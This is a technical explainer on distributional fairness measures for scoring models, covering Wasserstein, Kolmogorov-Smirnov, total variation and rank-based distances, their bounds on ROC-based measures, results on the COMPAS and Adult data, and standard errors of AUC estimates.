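*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) compares three versions of the Wasserstein distance. W₁ is the average gap between the two groups' scores at the same rank, W₂ is the root-mean-square gap, and W∞ is the largest gap. If three of four matched pairs have equal scores and the fourth pair is 40 points apart, the three distances are 10, 20 and 40 points. A regulator who cares most about large individual gaps might prefer W₂ or W∞, but only W₁ equals an average gap in acceptance rates over thresholds.

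This work uses squared distances mainly because regression models usually minimise squared error. A parity constraint forces some of a model's predictions away from the most accurate ones. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) shows that the smallest possible increase in squared error is a weighted sum of squared W₂ distances, each between a group's original and adjusted predictions. Using W₂ therefore puts the disparity and the loss of accuracy in the same units. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) also measures unfairness with W₂, comparing each group's predictions with a kind of average of all the groups' distributions.

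In insurance, equal averages are a tempting goal because an insurer's premiums must cover its claims on average. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, analyse a motor insurance data set in which the predicted chance of a claim averages 8.94 percent for men and 8.20 percent for women. Raising every woman's premium by 5.8 percent and lowering every man's by 3 percent would make the averages equal. The authors call this weak demographic parity and consider the adjustment too simple, because it ignores other differences between the two distributions. For two normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, the squared distance has two terms:

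W₂² = (μ_A − μ_B)² + (σ_A − σ_B)²

Making the means equal eliminates only the first term. If women's premiums had the same average as men's but were more spread out, women would disproportionately get both the cheapest and the most expensive policies. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) measures demographic parity only by the ratio of average premiums, which would miss this difference in spread. It also incorrectly states that equal averages imply independence.

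### The choice of scale

The Wasserstein distance depends on the units of the score. Converting a score from a scale of 0 to 100 to one of 300 to 850 multiplies the distance by 5.5, but dividing by the length of the scale corrects for this. That correction generally does not work for transformations that stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

The output of a logistic regression, for example, can be a probability p or log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Both put people in the same order, and a lender who converts the threshold along with the scores makes the same decisions. If the scores in the running example are percentages, B's lowest and highest positives are both 0.25 below their counterparts in A as probabilities, but 1.02 and 1.58 below as log-odds. The Wasserstein distance between the groups' positives is 1.21 in log-odds.

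Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the distance can't be divided by the length of the scale. Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest dividing by a reference length instead, such as twice the standard deviation of the scores. Another option is the range of the observed scores, which gives a distance of 0.29 for the probabilities and 0.24 for the log-odds, even though everyone's rank is the same on both scales.

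Becker and colleagues warn that a company could hide a disparity by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups differ little and compressing the parts where they differ a lot. In the running example, every score lies between 5 and 90. The company could compress that range to a tenth of its width and stretch the empty ends to fill the rest of the scale. Each old threshold would have an exact equivalent on the new scale, so the lender could make the same decisions, but the distance would fall from 25 points to 2.5.

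Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Han and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should stay the same when a transformation preserves the order of the scores, though their own measure, ABCC, does not meet this criterion. Miroshnikov and colleagues argue that a measure should change unless the transformation shifts all scores by the same amount. For example, they say a measure of income inequality should reflect how far apart two groups' incomes are.

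The disagreement largely disappears once the use of the score is known. If a lender uses the score only to decide who passes, its units are arbitrary, and it makes more sense to replace each score with its rank in the population before measuring the distance. If the score sets a price or a dose, people experience the units directly. An insurer that charges members of A $500 and members of B $600 creates a $100 difference, and taking logarithms of the premiums would not shrink it. Similarly, when a model sets a drug dose, a gap in milligrams is a difference in treatment.

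This defence of the Wasserstein distance works only if the analyst measures the distance in units that affect people. In Fannie Mae's price table, the charge for a given type of loan is the same for every credit score of 780 or more. A borrower with a score of 790 therefore faces the same charge as one with 820, but a borrower with 770 may face a different one. An audit of these prices should measure the distance between the groups' charges rather than between their credit scores.

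## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and density-based distances

The Wasserstein distance, divided by the length of the scale, is the average gap in acceptance rates over all thresholds. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap at any of them:

KS(A, B) = maximum over t of |F(t; A) − F(t; B)|

If the KS distance is 0.1, no lender who applies one threshold to everyone can accept the two groups at rates more than 10 percentage points apart. A company like SCHUFA, which does not set its customers' thresholds, could give them this guarantee. A small average gap does not guarantee this, because the gap can still be large over a narrow range of scores.

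In the running example, the KS distance is 0.75 among both positives and negatives. The gap reaches this value at thresholds between 55 and 60 and between 65 and 70 for positives, and between 25 and 30 for negatives. The KS distance between all of A and all of B is only 0.5. Half of each group repays, so the overall gap at any threshold is the average of the gaps among positives and negatives, and those two gaps peak at different thresholds. An auditor who checked only independence would underestimate the worst gap in error rates.

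The KS distance does not show where the largest gap occurs or which group it favours. In the earlier example of crossing curves, the KS distance between the groups' good borrowers is 0.5, but some thresholds favour A by that amount and others favour B. The largest gap may also occur at a threshold that nobody uses. In the running example, a lender whose threshold is never below 80 would see a gap of at most 0.25 among positives. As with the average gap, an auditor can restrict the measure to plausible thresholds.

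### Order matters, distance does not

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, point out that the KS distance stays the same under any increasing one-to-one transformation of the scale. If a function g transforms every score this way, the people who scored above t now score above g(t), so the gap between the groups at t becomes the gap at g(t). The distance is therefore the same for probabilities and log-odds, and a company could not reduce it by compressing part of the scale. The same transformation has to apply to both groups. Subtracting another 25 points from B's scores alone would raise the KS distance among positives from 0.75 to 1.

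This property has a cost, which is that the size of the differences between scores no longer matters. If everyone in A scores 51 and everyone in B scores 50, the KS distance is 1, just as it would be with scores of 90 and 10. Nor does it matter how wide the range of bad thresholds is. As a result, the KS and Wasserstein distances can disagree about which of two scores is worse:

| | A's scores | B's scores | KS distance | Wasserstein-1 distance |
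|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score X | 60, 61, 62, 63 | 56, 57, 58, 59 | 1 | 4 points |
| Score Y | 50, 60, 70, 90 | 10, 50, 60, 70 | 0.25 | 20 points |

With score X, a threshold of 59 accepts everyone in A and no one in B, but thresholds below 56 or above 63 give both groups the same acceptance rate. With score Y, the acceptance rates differ by 25 percentage points at every threshold from 10 to 90. Score X is worse if a lender might set its threshold near 59. If the lender uses the score to set a price, score Y is probably worse, because the groups' scores are further apart on average.

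### Bounds on the other measures

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so

W₁(A, B) ÷ length of the scale ≤ KS(A, B).

For the positives in the running example, the Wasserstein distance is 0.25 and the KS distance is 0.75. The two are equal only when the gap is the same at every threshold. The Wasserstein distance gives no useful upper bound on the KS distance. If everyone in group A has the same score and everyone in group B has a slightly lower one, the Wasserstein distance shrinks to zero as the two scores approach each other, while the KS distance stays at 1.

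The KS distance also limits the average equality gap (AEG), Pr(A > B) − ½. Suppose that both distributions are continuous and the KS distance is K. Take a member of A whose score is at least as high as that of a share u of A. This person outscores at most a share u + K of B, and never more than all of B. With continuous scores, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across A's members, so averaging over them gives

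Pr(A > B) ≤ ∫₀¹ min(u + K, 1) du = (1 − K²)/2 + K = ½ + K − K²/2.

The first term of the middle expression is the area up to u = 1 − K, and the second is the area beyond it, where the limit is 1. Exchanging A and B gives the same limit in the other direction, so

|AEG| ≤ K − K²/2.

The bound also holds for scores with ties or gaps, as in the running example. Spreading each score evenly over a tiny interval, the same one for both groups, makes the distributions continuous without changing K or the AEG.

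A KS distance K above ½ also means that the AEG cannot be zero. Suppose that a share p of A and p + K of B score at or below the threshold with the largest gap. Every member of A above the threshold outscores every member of B at or below it. These pairs make up a share (1 − p)(p + K) of all pairs, which is at least K, so the AEG is at least K − ½. Among positives in the running example, K is 0.75, so the AEG must lie between 0.25 and 0.469; it is 0.4375. When K is 0.5 or less, the AEG can be zero, as it is in the example with crossing curves.

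### Total variation and the area between density curves

Total variation is the largest difference between the groups' shares in any set of scores. The KS distance considers only the sets a threshold can create, such as all scores above 60, while total variation also allows bands and combinations of bands. It is therefore at least as large as the KS distance. When each group's scores have a density f, a smooth curve that shows how common each score is, total variation is half the area between the two curves:

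TV(A, B) = ½ ∫ |f(t; A) − f(t; B)| dt

If the curves cross only once, as they do for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, total variation (TV) equals the KS distance. In the example where A's good borrowers score 45 and 55 and B's score 20 and 80, total variation is 1, twice the KS distance, because a rule that accepted only scores between 40 and 60 would accept all of A's good borrowers and none of B's. Few lenders would use such a rule. Total variation is more useful for measuring how well a score predicts group membership. When the groups are equally large, someone who sees only a person's score can guess the group correctly with probability at most (1 + TV)/2.

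Han and colleagues, who proposed ABCC, also proposed ABPC, the area between the density curves. They describe ABPC as the total variation distance, but it is twice that distance as usually defined and runs from 0 to 2. Gibbs and Su note that some authors define total variation this way, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025), which is about allocating scarce resources, lists both ABPC and ABCC as measures of whole distributions.

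Total variation, like the Wasserstein distance, can be defined by matching people in one group with people in the other. It is the smallest share of pairs with unequal scores that any matching can achieve. The Wasserstein distance weights each pair by the gap between its scores, whereas total variation treats a gap of 0.1 points the same as a gap of 80.

A small shift between two narrow distributions can bring total variation close to its maximum of 1. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are one point apart. Total variation is 0.04 if the standard deviation is 10, but almost 1 if it is 0.1, because the scores then hardly overlap. The Wasserstein distance is one point in both cases. The KS distance has the same weakness as total variation in this example, but total variation can also reach its maximum when the KS distance is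 small. If group A's members score 10, 20, 30, ..., 100 and group B's score 9, 19, 29, ..., 99, the KS distance is 0.1 and total variation is 1.

Han and colleagues' results may contain a real case. On the Adult income data, they trained a model adversarially, so that a second model could not predict sex from the scores. Compared with an ordinary neural network, this reduced the difference in average scores between men and women by 98 percent, to 0.56 percentage points, but ABPC fell only from 0.99 to 0.88. The model's accuracy was 76 percent, about what it would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. Most of its scores probably fell in a narrow range, where even a trivial difference between the groups produces a large ABPC. ABPC was also very unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.43 over ten runs.

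### Why density-based measures need bins or a bandwidth

Analysts can calculate the KS and Wasserstein distances directly from a list of scores. Total variation is harder to calculate because two people rarely have the same score when scores have many decimal places. If no member of A shares a score with a member of B, the raw total variation is 1, however similar the groups are, so the analyst has to decide how close two scores must be to count as the same.

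The Model Absolute Density Distance (MADD), a measure from education research, does this with a histogram. In *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, Verger, Fan and colleagues divide the score scale into equal bins, take the difference between the two groups' shares in each bin, and add up the absolute values. Like ABPC, MADD ranges from 0 to 2. They designed it to test independence because they do not trust labels such as passing or failing a course, which may reflect past disadvantage.

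The bin width can determine the answer. For all members of A and B in the running example, with bins starting at zero:

| Bin width in points | MADD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10, 20, 25 or 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

Very narrow bins separate every member of A from every member of B, and a single bin puts everyone together. Verger and colleagues at first left the choice of bin width to the analyst. They now calculate MADD for many widths and look for the range over which it varies least, which in this example would be 10 to 50. They also use the group sizes to estimate the best width roughly. For two groups of 1,000 people, the estimate is about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they expect the best width to be somewhat smaller. They have to set a minimum length for the stable range, and they acknowledge that their setting is arbitrary. Auditors who compare models should at least report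 the width they used.

For ABPC, Han and colleagues estimate the density by replacing each score with a small bell curve and adding the curves up. The width of the bell curve, or bandwidth, plays the same role as the bin width. As samples grow, estimates of ABPC approach the true value more slowly than those of ABCC. One of ABPC's main attractions is that its true value does not change when an invertible transformation stretches the scale. An estimate with a fixed bandwidth can change, however, because stretching moves scores apart while the bell curves stay the same width.

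Other density-based distances have the same problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, penalise a model during training with a distance that also requires a bandwidth. This distance is zero when the groups' densities are identical and infinite when they do not overlap, so it can react even more strongly than total variation to a small shift between narrow distributions.

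### The KS distance in recent fairness work

Researchers mostly use the KS distance to test independence. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, list it with total variation and the Wasserstein distance as a way to avoid relying on a single threshold. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, define demographic parity as a KS distance of zero and use the distance in all their experiments. In one experiment, a model predicts how many daily activities older Americans need help with, and the groups are married and unmarried people. The model outputs the logarithm of the expected number. The KS distance is the same for the logarithm and the number itself, but the Wasserstein distance would depend on which is used.

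*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports KS figures of 0.338, 0.282 and 0.216 for three pairs of racial groups scored by a model that predicts income. The corresponding Wasserstein distances are 0.256, 0.209 and 0.143. The paper labels the KS figures as p-values, but they look like distances. P-values this large would mean that chance could easily explain the differences, yet a classifier could distinguish the first pair of groups from their scores with an AUC of 0.709. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the average gap in acceptance rates (the Wasserstein distance) is about two thirds to three quarters of the largest gap (the KS distance), so the disparity extends over much of the scale.

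*mFARM* (Adappanavar et al., 2025) used the KS distance to audit four open language models that advise on emergency care and opioid prescriptions. The study used 13 versions of each patient's case, one with no race or gender and 12 with different combinations of the two. It measured the KS distance between the model's probabilities for each combination and for the neutral version, and set any distance that was not statistically significant to zero. The score is 1 minus the average distance, so the best possible score is 1.

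With full clinical information, seven of the eight combinations of model and task scored 1.00 on the KS measure, but race and gender could still have had an effect. On the emergency task, Qwen 2.5 scored 1.00 on the KS measure but only 0.63 on a measure of mean differences. The mean-difference measure compares versions of the same patient's case, so it can detect a small shift that recurs from patient to patient. The KS test can miss such a shift because it treats the versions as separate samples.

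When the prompt contained only the patient's age and main complaint, Qwen's KS score fell to 0.281, which implies an average distance of about 0.72 from the neutral version. This is a very large effect, but not necessarily a large gap between groups. If mentioning any race and gender moved the probabilities in the same direction, all 12 combinations could be far from the neutral version and close to one another. Comparing the combinations directly would show how much they differ.

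The KS distance can also compare errors instead of scores. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) applies it to models that estimate where a person is looking, measuring how much the distribution of error sizes differs between demographic groups. A distance of zero would then mean equal accuracy, which is a different requirement from independence.

### The other KS statistic in credit scoring

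Lenders have long used the same formula for a different purpose. In credit scoring, "KS" usually means the largest gap between the distribution functions of good and bad borrowers, which equals the largest difference between the true and false positive rates. It measures how well a score separates the two groups of borrowers, so a higher value is better. According to *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), lenders usually consider values from 0.3 to 0.7 acceptable, while a value below 0.2 may indicate a poor model and one above 0.8 may indicate overfitting.

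In the running example, the credit-scoring KS is 0.75 within each group, which indicates a strong model, but the KS distance between the two groups' good borrowers is also 0.75, which is a severe disparity. The difference between the groups' credit-scoring KS values would not reveal this disparity because, like the within-group AUC gap, it is unaffected by a shift in one group's scores.

Fair-lending analysts use the term in both senses. FairPlay's *The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test*, a web page from a software vendor, describes the test as a way to compare credit scores between groups and treats a high value as a possible sign of bias. A report that gives a "KS" value should state which two sets of people the value compares.

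In workshop slides, the American bank regulator OCC (2006) warned that lenders seldom set their threshold where the credit-scoring KS is largest and often use several thresholds. The statistic may therefore be a poor guide to how a model performs where lenders make decisions. The same criticism applies to the KS distance between groups, which can come from a threshold that no lender uses, although the gap at the thresholds they do use cannot exceed it. That limit can fail if an analyst calculates the KS only at the boundaries between tenths of the scores, a common shortcut in credit scoring, because the largest gap may lie between two boundaries.

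## Measuring distance in ranks, and how it bounds the AUC measures

The KS distance does not depend on the units of a score, but it describes only the threshold where the groups differ most. The Wasserstein distance averages over thresholds, but its value depends on the score's scale. In 2024 Becker and colleagues proposed a measure that averages over thresholds and is the same on any scale. They replace each person's score with its rank in the whole population and then calculate the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' rank distributions.

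The 16 people in the running example have these ranks, from 1 for the lowest score to 16 for the highest:

| Set | Ranks |
|---|---|
| A⁺ | 11, 14, 15, 16 |
| B⁺ | 5, 8, 10, 12 |
| A⁻ | 4, 6, 9, 13 |
| B⁻ | 1, 2, 3, 7 |

Matching the positives in order gives differences of 6, 6, 5 and 4 ranks, an average of 5.25. Dividing by 16, the number of people, gives the distance among positives, R⁺, as 21/64, or 0.328. The negatives differ by 3, 4, 6 and 6 ranks, so their distance, R⁻, is 19/64, or 0.297. Separation requires both distances to be zero.

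R⁺ is also an average gap in true positive rates. Pick one of the 16 people at random and accept everyone who scores higher. Over the 16 possible picks, the gap between A's and B's true positive rates averages 0.328. For a large population, the formula is

R⁺ = ∫ |F(t; A⁺) − F(t; B⁺)| f(t) dt

where f(t) is the density of everyone's scores at t. Without f, this would be the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Replacing scores with ranks stretches the crowded parts of the scale and compresses the empty ones until each person takes up the same width, so a threshold counts in proportion to how many people score near it.

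This weighting suits a user who knows nothing about how many people will pass, because it treats every acceptance rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. It also discards the size of the differences between scores. In the previous section, score X put four members of A just above four members of B, and score Y put the groups much further apart on average. The rank-based distance is 0.5 for X and 0.219 for Y, so X is worse by this measure, as it is by the KS distance, while Y is worse by the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

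### Four areas between ROC curves

Becker and colleagues use the rank-based distance to connect the distributional measures with those based on the ROC curve. They first plot each group's true positive rate against the share of the whole population that passes. Each person takes up an equal part of the horizontal axis, so the area between A's curve and B's is R⁺. Both are ROC curves in a broad sense, because an ROC curve can compare any two sets, and each of these compares one group's positives with the whole population.

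The next step is to split the population into the four sets. A threshold at a random person's score is at the score of one of A's negatives with probability w(A⁻), the share of the population in that set, and likewise for the others. If T(A⁻) is the average absolute gap in true positive rates at the scores of A's negatives, then

R⁺ = w(A⁺) T(A⁺) + w(A⁻) T(A⁻) + w(B⁺) T(B⁺) + w(B⁻) T(B⁻)

Each T is an area between two ROC curves. T(A⁻) is the area between A's ordinary ROC curve, which compares A⁺ with A⁻, and the curve that compares B⁺ with A⁻. T(B⁻) is the same area with B's negatives on the horizontal axis. T(A⁺) has A's positives on the horizontal axis, so A's curve is the diagonal, and T(A⁺) is the area between the diagonal and the curve that compares B⁺ with A⁺.

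R⁻ splits up in the same way, with average gaps in false positive rates, N, in place of T. In the running example, counting a person at the threshold as half above it, the eight terms are:

| Thresholds at the scores of | T, average gap in true positive rates | N, average gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| A⁻ | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| B⁺ | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| B⁻ | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
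| Average | 0.328 | 0.297 |

In the T column, 0.4375 equals the average equality gap (AEG) among positives, and 0.375 and 0.0625 equal the differences D₃ and D₅ from the section on equal AUCs. They match because no threshold in the example gives B the higher true positive rate. If some thresholds gave A the higher rate and others B, the gaps would partly cancel in the AUC differences but not in the T terms, so the T terms would be larger.

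The split also shows that the measure is less standardised than its name suggests, because its maximum depends on the share p of the population that is positive. A same-label term such as T(A⁺) cannot exceed one half, since the area between an ROC curve and the diagonal is at most half the square. R⁺ therefore cannot exceed 1 − p/2. This maximum is 0.75 when half of all borrowers repay and 0.55 when 90 percent do, so a value of 0.3 is relatively more severe in the second population.

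The weights also depend on the sizes of the groups. Suppose A had nine times as many members as B, with every set's scores distributed as before. The gap at each threshold would be the same, but R⁺ would rise from 0.328 to 0.391. If B were nine times as large as A instead, R⁺ would be 0.266. Pinned AUC has a similar weakness, and the remedy for both is to report the components separately. Becker and colleagues recommend their measure for comparing models, populations and time periods. It works well for comparing two models tested on the same people, but a change in the measure over time could come from a change in who applies.

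### How the distances bound the ROC measures

ABROCA is the area between the two groups' ROC curves. Becker and colleagues define a cross-group counterpart, the area between the curve that compares A⁺ with B⁻ and the curve that compares B⁺ with A⁻. This area is at least as large as the absolute xAUC disparity, and equals it when the curves don't cross.

Both areas have upper limits in terms of T and N. To get from A's ROC curve to B's, first replace A's negatives with B's, which moves the curve by an area of N(A⁺). Then replace A's positives with B's, which moves it by T(B⁻). The direct area between two curves cannot exceed the sum of the areas along a detour, so

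ABROCA ≤ N(A⁺) + T(B⁻).

Swapping the positives first gives another limit on ABROCA, T(A⁻) + N(B⁺). The two limits on the area between the cross-group curves are T(A⁻) + N(A⁺) and T(B⁻) + N(B⁺). For each area, the two limits add up to the same four terms, so neither area can exceed half of their sum. In the running example the four terms sum to 0.875, so the bound is 0.4375. The cross-group area equals this bound, and ABROCA is zero.

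R⁺ + R⁻ contains each of these four terms, weighted by the share of one of the sets. If m is the share of the smallest set, every weight is at least m. The remaining terms compare people with the same label and are at least as large as the absolute AEGs. Becker and colleagues combine these facts into a theorem:

R⁺ + R⁻ ≥ (m/2) × (ABROCA + cross-group area + 2|AEG among positives| + 2|AEG among negatives|)

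(Their printed statement has the word "constant" in place of one AEG term, but the proof gives the full version.) The same steps support a tighter bound:

R⁺ + R⁻ ≥ 2m × (the larger of the two areas) + p |AEG among positives| + (1 − p) |AEG among negatives|

For the running example, R⁺ + R⁻ is 0.625. The published theorem guarantees that it is at least 0.258, and the tighter version gives exactly 0.625.

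If both distances are zero, both ROC areas are zero, but the areas can also be zero when a distance is not. In the earlier example, A's two good borrowers score between B's two, and every defaulter scores below all four. The within-group and cross-group ROC curves are then perfect, so both areas are zero, but R⁺ is 0.125 if half of the population defaults.

Becker and colleagues also prove that the two ROC areas are equal if either distance is zero. For example, if A's positives have the same scores as B's, swapping them turns the within-group curves into the cross-group ones without changing the curves. A large difference between the two areas is therefore a sign that separation fails among both positives and negatives.

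### Results for COMPAS and the Adult data

The 2024 experiments include the published COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10 and are reversed so that a higher score is better for the defendant. The data file covers 7,214 people. According to *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, a course chapter on ProPublica's investigation, 3,696 of them are Black and 2,454 are white, so the comparison involves 6,150. The paper describes the score as a prediction of violent reoffending, but the example code for Fair-Scoring, the paper's open-source package, uses the score and outcome for reoffending in general.

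| Measure | COMPAS, Black and white defendants |
|---|---|
| R⁺, people who did not reoffend | 0.161 |
| R⁻, people who reoffended | 0.154 |
| ABROCA | 0.016 |
| Cross-group area | 0.273 |

If a court set its threshold at the score of a random defendant, a white defendant who did not reoffend would on average be 16 percentage points more likely to pass than a Black defendant who did not. Among reoffenders the gap is 15 points, and both gaps are entirely in favour of white defendants. ABROCA, by contrast, is so small that chance could easily explain it. Kallus and Zhou found the same contrast with their own model, so the contrast does not depend on how the model was built.

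The theorem's bounds are too loose to tell us much about these results. The smallest of four sets can hold at most a quarter of the population. Even if it holds a full quarter, and we leave out the AEG terms, the published bound on the sum of the two ROC areas is 8 × 0.315, or 2.52, although the sum can't exceed 2. In the same best case, the tighter version limits each area to 0.63, more than twice the 0.273 that Becker and colleagues measured.

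The Adult data, on 32,561 people, show more clearly why within-group curves can mislead. Three models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups are women and men. Fair-Scoring's *Adult* notebook calculates the measures on the 30 percent of people held back for testing:

| Measure | Logistic regression | Logistic regression without sex | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.922 |
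| R⁺, high earners | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| R⁻, lower earners | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| ABROCA | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| Cross-group area | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.129 |

For all three models, 98 percent of ABROCA is in women's favour, because the models rank women against other women more accurately than they rank men against other men. But both rank-based distances and the cross-group area are almost entirely to women's disadvantage. Becker and colleagues conclude that women have lower true and false positive rates at every common threshold.

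The ranks help to explain how both can be true. When nearly all of a distance in ranks is in one direction, it is about equal to the difference in average rank. The logistic regression therefore places high-earning women about 11 percentile points below high-earning men, and lower-earning women about 16 points below lower-earning men. This puts women's two income classes about 6 points further apart than men's, which makes them easier to distinguish. The ordinary Wasserstein distances given earlier would suggest the opposite, because the distance is larger for high earners (0.161) than for lower earners (0.118). Most people in these data have low scores, so ranks give more weight to gaps at the low end of the scale.

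Removing sex from the logistic regression cut R⁺ by about a third and R⁻ by about a quarter but left ABROCA almost unchanged, so an auditor who tracked only ABROCA would have missed both reductions. XGBoost, which used sex, had a smaller distance than the logistic regression without sex among high earners but a larger one among lower earners.

### Do the distances outperform the ROC measures?

Becker and colleagues claim that their measures outperform the ROC-based ones because they detect significant biases that the ROC-based ones miss. Their real data support this only for the within-group ROC measure. The cross-group area also detected the bias for COMPAS and all three Adult models, where it was statistically significant and pointed in the same direction as the rank-based distances.

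Becker and colleagues simulated the case in which both ROC measures fail, drawing the scores of all four sets from normal distributions. They fixed the negatives' average scores at −1 in A and −1.3 in B, set the positives' averages to r in A and 1.2r in B, and increased r. As r grows, the positives in both groups come to outscore all the negatives, so both ROC measures shrink towards zero even though the distance between the groups' positives grows. At r = 25, a random positive from B outscores a random positive from A with probability 0.85, yet hardly any positive in either group scores below a negative.

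Whether a measure should count this difference as bias depends on how the scores are used. Every good borrower ranks above every defaulter, so a lender with enough money for all the good borrowers could put its threshold in the wide gap between the two and treat everyone correctly. If the lender could afford to lend to only half of the good borrowers, most of the loans would go to B. If it priced loans by score, B's good borrowers would also pay less than A's. The rank-based distance is the better warning in the last two situations, but in the first it measures a difference that affects nobody.

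The distances can also understate a ranking problem when one label is rare. Suppose each group has 500 negatives and five positives. The positives have the same scores in both groups. So do 450 of each group's negatives, who rank below everyone else. The other 50 negatives in A score just above the positives, and the other 50 in B score just below them. The within-group AUC is 0.9 in A and 1 in B, so ABROCA is 0.1, and the cross-group area is also 0.1. But R⁺ is zero because the positives have the same scores, and R⁻ is only 0.006 because the groups differ in a tenth of their negatives, by 60 ranks out of 1,010.

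An auditor who saw 0.006 would probably dismiss it, although a tenth of A's negatives outrank every positive in either group. This is consistent with the theorem because m is less than half a percent here. If the smallest set holds 1 percent of the population, even the tighter bound only limits each ROC area to 50 times R⁺ + R⁻, so a total distance of 0.02 rules out nothing. Requiring the rank-based distances to be exactly zero is a stronger condition than requiring the same of the ROC measures, but real audits almost never find distances of exactly zero.

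Fair-Scoring's *Concepts* page also objects that ROC-based measures lack a clear connection to one of the fairness concepts. The theorem supplies part of that connection, since a true area above zero proves that separation fails, though an area of zero does not prove that it holds. An auditor can reasonably report R⁺ and R⁻ to describe the gap in error rates, and the cross-group AUCs to show whether that gap puts one group's negatives above the other's positives.

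### Ties, other weights and later measures

Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, adopt the rank-based distance for cases where the order of the scores is what matters. They also correct it, because the average gap over thresholds equals the distance between ranks for continuous scores, but the two can differ when many people have the same score. This is the case in COMPAS, which has only ten possible scores.

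In their counterexample, everyone in one group scores 0 and the other group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With equally large groups, the average gap in acceptance rates is 0.75. If a person's rank is the share of the population who score the same or lower, the distance between the groups' ranks is only 0.25. Franks and Miroshnikov make the distance equal the average gap again by counting only people who score strictly lower. The discrepancy comes from thresholds at exactly 0, where the gap depends on whether people at the threshold pass. The correction assumes that only people above the threshold pass. If people at the threshold also passed, the average gap would be 0.25, and the original definition of rank would be correct.

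They also generalise the measure by letting the analyst choose how likely each threshold is and how heavily to penalise each gap. If the lender in the running example expects to accept between four and eight of the 16 applicants, with each number equally likely, the gap in true positive rates averages 0.6, nearly twice R⁺. An analyst can also square the gap to penalise large disparities more, or use the ratio of the two acceptance rates, an extension that Becker and colleagues had left for later. Ratios matter most when few people pass. Acceptance rates of 2 and 1 percent differ by only one percentage point, but one group is twice as likely to pass.

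Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, also use ranks and no threshold, but they rank people by the size of the model's prediction error instead of by score. Their measure tests whether one group has more of the large errors. In simulations, unequal group sizes could make an unfair model appear fairer than a fair one on the measure alone, so they add a significance test that corrects for this. On American mortgage data, the test rejected fairness for all four models they tried.

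Equal errors are a different goal from equal ranks. If the scores in the running example are predicted percentages, the average error is 36 percentage points in both groups, because the 25-point shift makes the predictions for B's good borrowers worse and those for its defaulters better by the same amount. Comparing errors without separating borrowers by true label would show almost no disparity, even though B's good borrowers rank on average five places below A's.

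Fair-Scoring calculates the rank-based distances by default. On request, it also calculates the ordinary Wasserstein distance, both ROC areas and a calibration measure. For each measure, it reports how much of the gap favours each group. Its change log lists version 0.2.1, from August 2024, as the latest release. Users need to specify which label is favourable and whether high scores are good, since in the COMPAS file, for example, high scores go to the defendants rated most dangerous.

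## Estimating the measures from a finite sample

An AUC gap or a Wasserstein distance describes a whole population, but auditors usually have only a sample. Even if two groups have the same AUC and score distribution in the population, these will almost never match exactly in the sample. Auditors therefore need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### The standard error of an AUC

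The AUC of a sample is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative. A group with 50 positives and 50 negatives has 2,500 pairs, but these provide less information than 2,500 independent observations because each person appears in 50 of them. If one positive scores unusually low, many of that person's pairs are ranked incorrectly.

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that takes this overlap into account. For an AUC of θ, with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the version in *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods* is

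SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate both from the AUC θ alone, with Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

For an AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.6, Q₂ is 0.643 and θ² is 0.5625. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the three terms in the numerator are 0.1875, 1.8375 and 3.9375. Dividing their sum by 2,500 gives a variance of 0.002385, so the standard error is 0.049. The AUC gap between two such groups has twice the variance, so its standard error is 0.069. Chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 0.135 in either direction in 95 percent of samples.

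Adding people with the more common label helps much less than the number of pairs suggests:

| Positives | Negatives | Pairs | Standard error at an AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 250,000 | 0.040 |
| 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 0.015 |

With 50 positives, the standard error of the AUC stays above 0.040 however many negatives there are. The reason is easiest to see for a score that carries no information. *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) gives the variance of its AUC as (n₀ + n₁ + 1)/(12n₀n₁), which is roughly one twelfth of 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. The larger fraction comes from the rarer label, and adding examples of the other label does not reduce it.

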